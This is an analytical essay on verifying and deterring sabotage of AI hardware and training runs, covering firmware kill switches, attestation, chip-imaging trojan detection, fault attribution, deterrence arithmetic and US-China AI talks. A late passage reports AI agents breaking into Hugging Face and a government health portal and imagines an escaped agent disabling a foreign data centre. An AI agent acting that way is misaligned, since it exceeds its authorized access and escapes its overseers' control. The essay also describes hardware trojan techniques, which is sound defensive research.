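A valid signature shows that somebody with the maker's key approved the exact file, but not that the maker knew what was in it. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers, had broken into the software company SolarWinds and added a backdoor to its updates before the company signed them. The signatures were therefore valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates.

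Reproducible builds would have helped to expose that change. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. Two builds from the same source usually differ slightly because the compiler records details such as the time of the build. If the maker removes those differences, anyone with the source code and the same tools can build an identical file and compare its hash with that of the maker's file. A backdoor inserted during the maker's build would then show up as a mismatch.

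Rebuilding a program from its source would not expose a backdoor in the source itself. In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer in charge of XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux machines, hid a backdoor in the official release files. Anyone who rebuilt the tool from those files would have reproduced the backdoor. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

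Attestation lets an inspector check a machine from a distance:

1. The maker puts a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The private key should never leave the chip.
2. As the device starts, it hashes each piece of firmware before running it, and stores the hashes where later software can't overwrite them.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, which stops the device from reusing an old report.
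4. The device signs the stored hashes together with that number.
5. The inspector checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

An attestation report identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. The approved values usually come from the maker, as in NVIDIA's monitoring service. Attestation therefore protects an operator from intruders, but enforcing a ban on hidden switches requires checking the maker's own code. If the maker put a kill switch in the official firmware, every chip would still correctly report that its firmware was genuine.

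Inspectors could get further by combining the three methods. They would read the source code, build the firmware from it themselves, and use attestation to confirm that the chips in a data centre run the same file. They would still have to recognise a kill switch, which could look like an ordinary mistake in the code that handles a rare error.

The result also depends on the key in the chip, because someone who extracts it can forge reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this purpose. A maker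 can rarely repair a hardware flaw after the sale, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

People find hidden switches in firmware, but sometimes only after a switch has disabled the system and given them a reason to look. In 2022, several Polish trains refused to start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired a hacker group called Dragon Sector, which reported that the trains' software contained code to lock a train that had stood for too long at a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denied putting it there and sued.

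### A channel that can deliver anything

Even a perfect inspection covers only the code the device is running that day. Since a firmware update can ruin a device, a maker that can send updates remotely needn't hide a kill switch in advance. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A company could have used the same channel to disable those computers deliberately.

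A capability ban that covered every means of disabling a system would therefore end remote patching, and technicians would have to visit each machine instead. If a visit took 15 minutes, patching 100,000 servers once would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Known flaws would stay unpatched for longer, giving attackers more ways in and probably leading to some of the overrides the ban was meant to prevent.

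A narrower rule could keep the update channel but end the maker's sole control over it. For example, it could require devices to reject any update unless both the maker and the operator have signed it. It could also require the maker to enter every update in a public log, and devices to reject any update missing from the log, so that the maker could not secretly send a special version to one customer. Inspectors could check both arrangements far more easily than they could prove that a system has no backdoor.

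This control would slow repairs, and the operators who trusted the maker least would probably wait longest to install genuine fixes. Most operators can't tell a harmful update from a harmless one by reading it, so their right to refuse mainly gives them time to test it or to wait until somebody else finds the problem. They may not be able to go back to the old version either, because many devices reject earlier firmware to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw.

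### Two buses underground

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them underground, where it could shut out external signals. Ruter reported that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

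Ruter had found an update and maintenance channel, which some headlines called a kill switch. There was no evidence that Yutong had ever used it to stop a bus. The Dutch bus was safer in this respect because it lacked a feature that many buyers want. Ruter noted that it could easily cut a bus off from the internet, and didn't conclude that it had to get rid of its Chinese buses. It planned stricter security requirements for future purchases and a delay on incoming updates so that it could examine them first.

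Tests like this can help enforce a rule against undisclosed connections. A bus has only a few ways to communicate, so engineers can isolate it and watch what it tries to contact. They might still miss a timer in the code or an altered circuit in a chip. A data centre that serves a model to the public is harder to isolate because it has to accept outside requests, any of which could carry a trigger.

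### Photographing a chip

A hardware trojan can work without a network connection, and no update can remove it. One way to find it is to compare the finished chip with its design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four generations of chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The industry labels generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The chips are mostly made of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform simple logical operations.

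In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a red team made ten changes to each chip's design files by adding or replacing cells. It changed the files because it couldn't rebuild finished chips, but either way the chip no longer matches the design. A blue team that didn't know where the changes were removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software then compared the cells in the images with the design.

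| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, although they affected only about one cell in 85,000. It also raised 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris. That is few for 3.4 million cells, but somebody would have to check every alarm, and on the 28 nm chip only one in 52 was real.

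AI chips are much larger and several generations newer. The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, whereas an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same rates, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the software would raise roughly 300,000 false alarms. More microscopes would reduce the time, but the smaller cells on newer chips also require sharper images.

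The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If the manufacturer altered the master pattern for a whole batch, examining one chip might be enough. If it altered only 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine 299 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 per chip, that would destroy about $9 million worth of chips, and inspectors could still miss the alteration.

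Puschner's team hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the three changes it had missed. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used software that compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It found every change in the original test and reduced the false alarms for three of the four chips. But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look identical, or nearly so, in the microscope images. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. The 28 nm chip had five pairs that the software couldn't tell apart at all, more than any of the other chips, and the researchers expect the problem to be worse in newer generations.

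Replacing two cells in a 28 nm design of a small open-source processor made the chip treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could have taken over the machine. Dorschel and colleagues didn't manufacture the altered chip, and the fault would become obvious as soon as a program tried something it shouldn't be able to do. A trojan that waits for a secret trigger would need more changes.

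Designers can choose this defence with little effect on chip size or power use. Avoiding the nine cell types in those five pairs made the processor's 28 nm design 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still put one of the forbidden cells into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Newer chips also have other weak points. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7 nm chip layouts against a red team of three experts, and even the best layouts had some weaknesses the red team could exploit.

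Both imaging studies assume that the original design is free of sabotage and that somebody tampers with it later, in transit or at the factory. If a designer such as NVIDIA put a kill switch in the design, the chip would match the design and imaging would show nothing wrong. Testing how the chip behaves wouldn't reliably expose the switch either. If it is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all.

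### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for inspecting AI aim to check how states use their chips. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do so: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leave traces in network traffic and electricity consumption. A hidden kill switch may do nothing for years and so leave no such traces.

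Baker and colleagues' methods for vetting equipment are more relevant. States could disclose chip designs to each other, scan finished chips and watch the manufacturing. Inspectors would then need to check that the scanned circuits match the designers' source code, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Solving it would let inspectors detect changes made by a dishonest factory. They would still have to read and understand the source code of a chip with tens of billions of transistors to find anything a dishonest designer had hidden in it.

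Whistleblowers and interviews may be the best way to learn of a hidden switch for now, because they don't depend on finding it in the product. A government that wanted to disable thousands of chips at once would need people to design the switch, hide it, test it and guard the key, and one of them might talk. Whistleblowers and interviews are less promising against a saboteur in a factory, because a single person with access to the files could swap the cells, as Dorschel and colleagues note.

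*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. For instance, inspectors can count chips and install cameras if the chips can't reliably report their own location. Physical access helps less with hidden switches, because an inspector can't tell what a chip's circuits do by looking at it. But inspectors could check a data centre's external connections and confirm that no update gets in without the operator's approval.

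Baker and colleagues warn that the inspectors' own equipment, such as network taps and sensors, could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, public design, take a random sample of the devices apart, and keep the devices off the internet so that nobody can send a command to many of them at once. A power meter can be very simple, so it is easier to vet than an AI chip or a flexHEG processor.

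### What inspections would give away

Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed ways to inspect military AI and keep checking it between inspections in a 2021 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Continuous checks matter because a state could change its software after the inspectors leave, as Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security have pointed out. To look for hidden switches, inspectors would need the source code, the chip layouts and perhaps the model weights, which are some of the most valuable secrets an AI company or chip maker has. They would need access again after every important update.

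Britain has tried something similar with telecommunications equipment. In 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearance examined its products and source code. They struggled to confirm that the code they read matched the code running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were hard to reproduce. In 2019, the board overseeing the centre reported that the staff had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues over the previous year. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. Although the staff had had unusually good access for nearly a decade, the board could offer only limited assurance that the risks were manageable.

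Those vulnerabilities are a problem for any treaty that relies on inspection. An inspector looking for a deliberate backdoor will also find accidental flaws, many of which would work just as well for sabotage. In Banbury, the inspectors came from the country whose networks were at risk, so they had good reason to get the flaws repaired. A Chinese inspector who found a flaw in the firmware of American data centres might prefer to tell Chinese intelligence, and an American inspector in China would face the same temptation. The treaty could require inspectors to report every flaw to the manufacturer, but nobody could verify that they had reported them all.

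## Can a breach be traced and punished?

Enforcing a use ban requires tracing each override to the culprit and punishing them, but it doesn't require finding hidden switches in advance. Tracing is often easy. A customer knows which cloud company closed its account, and Anthropic knew that the June directive came from the US government. Sabotage is much harder to trace, especially when a foreign state does it in secret.

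### An attack among ordinary faults

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 came to about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

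Clusters with more GPUs have more failures. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put the rate for a 100,000-GPU Meta cluster at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. They also sorted 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs by cause and left only seven unexplained. But most of their categories name the part that failed, such as memory or a network cable, and a part can fail because somebody tampered with it. Some drives in that job stopped accepting data because of a firmware bug. Malicious firmware might produce the same symptom, and an engineer who found the faulty drive would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

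A covert attacker would probably prefer errors that don't stop the run. Meta attributed 37 of the 678 interruptions to numerical errors, including silent ones that engineers noticed only when they tested the model. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

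ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has had similar trouble. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, collected incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. In more than a tenth of the incidents, the job hung, slowed down or started producing nonsense without a clear error message. One fault took over eight hours of stress testing to locate. The same symptom could also have different causes. Of 62 memory-access errors in the company's larger jobs, 41 came from its engineers' code and 21 from the machines or the software underneath. Neither company's classification has a category for sabotage.

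Operators also have good commercial reasons to destroy the evidence. ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines from the job without waiting to find out which one failed, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle is expensive. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's older method of restarting everything took up to ten minutes out of every 18, so Salpekar and colleagues redesigned the system to keep training while the affected group restarts. An investigator would want the faulty server left as it was, with its memory and logs intact.

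A ban could require operators to keep some of this evidence, and it needn't cost much. Meta's diagnostic tool typically holds less than a megabyte of recent data for each GPU. Saving all of it at every failure on a 100,000-GPU cluster would take less than 8 terabytes a day, which is very little for a data center that size. Keeping the failed servers would cost more, and a company might be reluctant to show the data or the servers to its own government, let alone a foreign one.

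### When one alarm in ten is real

Suppose an operator's test for sabotage flags 90% of deliberate failures and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones, and one failure in 400 is deliberate. These figures are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Out of 40,000 failures, 100 would be deliberate, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 798 of the 39,900 ordinary failures. Only 90 of the 888 flagged failures, or about 10%, would be deliberate.

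At that rate, a run with as many unexpected failures as Llama 3's would contain about one act of sabotage and produce eight false alarms. A cluster with 80 failures a day would produce a false alarm about every 15 hours. A company could tolerate this if it treated each alarm as a reason to look more closely, but an alarm alone would not justify accusing anyone.

Better testing helps a great deal. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, slightly more than half of the flagged failures would be sabotage. Applying a second test, as accurate as the original, to everything the first one flagged would raise the share to 84%, although the two together would miss 19% of the sabotage. This assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently, but a strange hardware fault that triggers a false alarm in one might well do the same in the other. The result also depends on how common sabotage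 is. If sabotage caused one failure in 4,000, only about 1% of the original test's alarms would be correct.

The cause of a mass failure is easier to narrow down than the cause of an isolated one. Ordinary wear does not make a thousand servers fail in the same minute, so investigators can concentrate on an attack or a shared fault such as a bad update. The timing of a failure is also evidence, because sabotage is more likely during a war or a diplomatic crisis. A ban would therefore be much easier to enforce against someone who stops a whole data centre than against someone who quietly degrades a training run. A careful attacker would do only as much damage as could pass for bad luck, but the ban would still have helped by making the attacks smaller.

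### Stuxnet and Viasat

Stuxnet shows how long a covert attack can go unexplained. The worm changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. According to the New York Times, the Iranians at first blamed faulty parts and their own engineers. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant, and researchers worked out its likely target within a few months.

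Researchers could tell from the code what Stuxnet did, but not who had ordered it. In June 2012, about two and a half years after the damage, the New York Times cited unnamed officials in reporting that the United States and Israel were responsible. Neither government has formally admitted it. The evidence that convinced most people came from insiders rather than technical analysis, and Iran could not have counted on getting it.

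Nobody was punished for the attack through any public legal process. US officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, which may have been retaliation, but that is a guess. In the best-known prosecution connected with Stuxnet, the retired American general James Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his conversations with journalists. President Obama pardoned him three months later.

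The attack on Viasat on 24 February 2022 was far more visible. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent genuine management commands to many modems at once. Most modems that had been active in Ukraine stopped working, along with many elsewhere in Europe. The company's investigators found within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory, according to DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*. The modems were repairable, but Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the fastest way to reconnect customers, iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack* reported.

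The security company SentinelOne identified the destructive program at the end of March and named it AcidRain. It shared code with VPNFilter, an earlier program that the FBI had attributed to the Russian military, according to iiab.live's *Viasat hack*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Shared code suggests the same attacker but doesn't prove it, since a different attacker can copy code.

On 10 May 2022, 75 days after the Viasat attack, the European Union blamed Russia on behalf of its 27 members. The Polish MFA's *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022) records similar statements by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The EU's foreign policy chief said the EU had never before formally blamed the Russian authorities for a cyberattack, according to Malay Mail (2022). Britain's statement cited "new UK and US intelligence", Advanced Television's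 *EU, US, UK blame Russia for Viasat hack* reported, but people outside those governments could not check that intelligence.

Attribution was faster than for Stuxnet because the damage was obvious, the victim was a company willing to publish its findings, and the attack came an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion supplied a motive and left most of the accusers with little reason to protect relations with Moscow. A state that sabotaged a rival's data centre in peacetime would leave investigators with far fewer clues.

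Even so, 75 days is three weeks longer than the period in which Meta counted its Llama 3 failures. An attacker who wanted to delay one training run could have succeeded before anyone accused it. The accusation also did Russia little visible harm. Table.Media's *EU holds Russia responsible for KA-SAT hack* (2022) noted that any further EU measures would need every member state's agreement. Western governments had already imposed much heavier sanctions over the invasion, so a separate penalty for the modems would have been hard to notice.

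A government can also attack through people it can disown. In July 2022 the EU said malicious cyber activity had increased significantly during the war in Ukraine, much of it by hackers and hacker groups, and warned that this could lead to misinterpretation and escalation (Regjeringen, *EU-erklæring om ondsinnede cyberhandlinger*). Identifying a hacker does not show whether a state gave the order. A ban would therefore need to make governments responsible for groups they direct or knowingly shelter, and specify how much proof an accuser must offer.

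### What the penalty has to outweigh

A ban deters a government that weighs costs and benefits if

p × L > G,

where G is what it would gain from the sabotage, L is what it would lose if the others punished it, and p is the chance that they would. At a 10% chance, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain. If delaying a rival's model by a month were worth $1 billion to the attacker, only a penalty of more than $10 billion would put it off.

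Ten per cent may not be too pessimistic, because p combines several chances. Suppose the victim recognises an attack half the time, can prove who did it in half of those cases, and persuades others to act in 40% of the cases it can prove. Multiplying the three gives 10%. Doubling any one of them would halve the penalty required, so a government that can't improve its forensic work may do just as well by getting its allies to agree in advance how to respond.

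Mistaken accusations weaken the ban even if they are rare. If a government that keeps the rule still faces a chance q of punishment, then obeying no longer keeps it safe, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > G.

If a saboteur has a 10% chance of being punished and an innocent person has a 2% chance, the penalty has to exceed 12.5 times the gain to deter sabotage. Lowering the standard of proof to catch more saboteurs can backfire because it also raises the chance of punishing innocent people. If the two chances rose to 15% and 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain.

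Sabotage is easier to deter when the attacker has to repeat it. A single act may delay a project by only a few weeks, so a long delay requires repeated attacks. If each of 12 attacks carries an independent 10% chance of punishment, the attacker has only a 28% chance of escaping punishment entirely. If it gains nothing unless it completes the campaign, a penalty of about 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter it. A government that needs just one delay, perhaps so that its own company can release a model first, is harder to deter.

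A government that sabotaged a rival to ensure its own survival, the motive behind MAIM, might accept almost any sanction, however much the penalty was multiplied. A ban backed by penalties is better suited to deterring opportunistic sabotage, where the attacker wants a commercial or military advantage but could manage without it.

The victim also needs a legal basis for punishing anyone. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach national security law, consider in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* how the United States might lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that no rule of international law makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself. They think corrupting data would probably not amount to a use of force, though it could count as unlawful intervention if it aimed to coerce China. They add that no state has called even Stuxnet a use of force,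 although many commentators do.

Corn and Jensen do not recommend such operations, and other lawyers read the rules on sovereignty more strictly. Still, their argument points to a change a treaty could make without any new technology, which is to make sabotage of AI systems clearly unlawful. A victim with good evidence could then respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations, such as suspending a trade concession. At present, the accused state can deny the facts and, if that fails, argue that the sabotage was lawful.

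### Earlier promises not to interfere

States have made comparable promises before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, and each side checked the other's compliance mainly with spy satellites. Article XII forbade either side to interfere with these satellites or deliberately hide things from them. It did not ban weapons that could destroy satellites, and both countries went on to test such weapons on their own targets.

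As far as anyone outside the two governments knows, neither broke the promise. Later arms treaties repeated it, even though the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. At least one incident looked like a breach. In late 1975, intense light from the Soviet Union dazzled American early-warning satellites, and the press suspected lasers. The Defense Department concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines.

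The treaty's drafters expected such problems and set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could privately raise doubts about compliance. Its duties expressly included questions of unintended interference with satellites. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement almost word for word, but AI operators would have far more accidents to ask about because their training runs fail every few hours.

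India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site since they first exchanged lists of sites in 1992, even during the Kargil war of 1999 or the fighting in May 2025. Rumours spread in 2025 that Indian missiles had hit a Pakistani nuclear storage site. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

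That agreement has no inspectors and no penalties, and each government reportedly doubted that the other's first list was complete. It has lasted anyway, probably because both sides have a lot to lose. Radiation from a damaged reactor could drift back into the attacker's country, and the other side could bomb a reactor in return. An attack on a reactor would also be hard to hide or mistake for an accident.

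The United Nations cyber norms of 2015 have a much worse record. Besides the norm on critical infrastructure, the experts who drafted them, including Russia's, agreed that states should protect the supply chain for computer products and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack but have not been able to put them on trial.

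The norm on hidden functions has not obviously restrained anyone either. In September 2024, thousands of pagers carried by members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded because somebody had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. A government could argue that the norm was written for peacetime and doesn't cover an attack on an enemy in an armed conflict, and the norm's wording is too vague to rule out that reading.

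The difference between these records fits the findings of Scharre and Lamberth (2022), whose *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* looks more broadly at attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times. They found that agreements do best when states want the restriction more than the weapon, know exactly what it forbids, can comply in practice, can see whether others comply, and need only a few countries to join. Verification needn't involve inspectors, because a state can sometimes rely on its own intelligence services. They argue that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime.

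By these standards, the satellite and nuclear rules had large advantages over the UN norms. Each bound two countries that could retaliate in kind and protected something specific, whose owner would probably notice an attack. The UN norms apply to every country, forbid something many governments find useful, let each government define "critical infrastructure," and include no agreed way of deciding whether anyone has broken them.

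A ban on sabotaging AI systems would fall somewhere between the past limits that held and those that failed. The United States and China could agree on it without waiting for anyone else, and it would be easy to obey, unlike the old limits on submarine warfare, which navies abandoned once they proved hard to follow in combat. "Do not disable the other side's data centres" is also a reasonably clear rule. But sabotage may be very valuable to a country that is behind, and neither side could be sure of detecting a covert breach. A rule limited to open, large-scale attacks would be more like the two that held, but operators would have to rely on their own security to protect training runs from covert interference.

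### Would one side cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign AI agreements and then break them. They argue that American agencies and companies would mostly obey because courts enforce the law, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that their Chinese counterparts did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and the Soviet Union's violations of nuclear agreements. They also consider verification close to impossible, because a model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to chips and move as fast as it can.

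The objection was made against limits on AI development, and it is weaker against a ban on sabotage. A side that cheats on a development limit may overtake a rival that has stopped. If it cheats on a sabotage ban, the honest side has still been free to train larger models, improve its security and build spare data centres. The honest side has given up only its own sabotage, which it could resume after leaving the agreement, so it doesn't need much trust in the other side to accept the ban.

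Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. Better detection, meaning a higher p, would not have helped, because nobody was willing to impose a penalty. The Soviet case is more encouraging than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States said that it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the violation continued, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Scharre and Lamberth observe that few agreements have had no violations, and that even partly successful ones can reduce harm.

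A corrupted training run, however, is harder to detect than a radar the size of an office block, which can't be hidden from a satellite, because the damage can look like ordinary technical problems. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is hard to answer for that kind of sabotage. A state that never learns of a breach will not retaliate, so the reciprocity that protected satellites and reactors would not protect its models.

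Their claim about asymmetry has some force here too, though Stuxnet makes it hard to believe that American institutions rule out covert sabotage. No treaty forbade Stuxnet. If one had, government lawyers in Washington would have had a stronger reason to object, and they could not have defended the operation with an argument like Corn and Jensen's that sabotage can be lawful. It is much less clear that lawyers in Beijing could stop an operation that the party leadership wanted. The United States might reasonably accept that disadvantage if it believes it has more to lose from sabotage than China does, and it probably would believe that if it has the leading AI companies.

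### A channel for incidents, but no pledge

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk, though earlier attempts went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

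In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", but the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

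None of the public accounts mentions a promise not to sabotage the other side's AI systems. The closest thing to a new commitment came in November, when President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The commitment also concerns how each country uses its own AI, so even a written version would not protect a data centre from attack. The September agreement called for another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

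The channel could still help with attribution. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that a likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia says that one of the company's agents breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent escaped from an American laboratory and disabled a Chinese data centre, investigators might correctly trace the attack to an American company's servers, but Chinese officials might wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered it. An early warning from Washington would make it easier to believe that the agent had escaped.

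Triolo says that for that to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. American companies may hesitate to hand over details that a rival could use against them. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

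A channel for warning others about one's own accidents is different from one that lets a victim ask about a suspected attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something closer to the second kind in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could add a similar duty to report unexplained failures in large data centres without first settling who may sabotage which systems. A guilty government would deny involvement, but an innocent one would have a chance to say it was not responsible before its rival retaliated.
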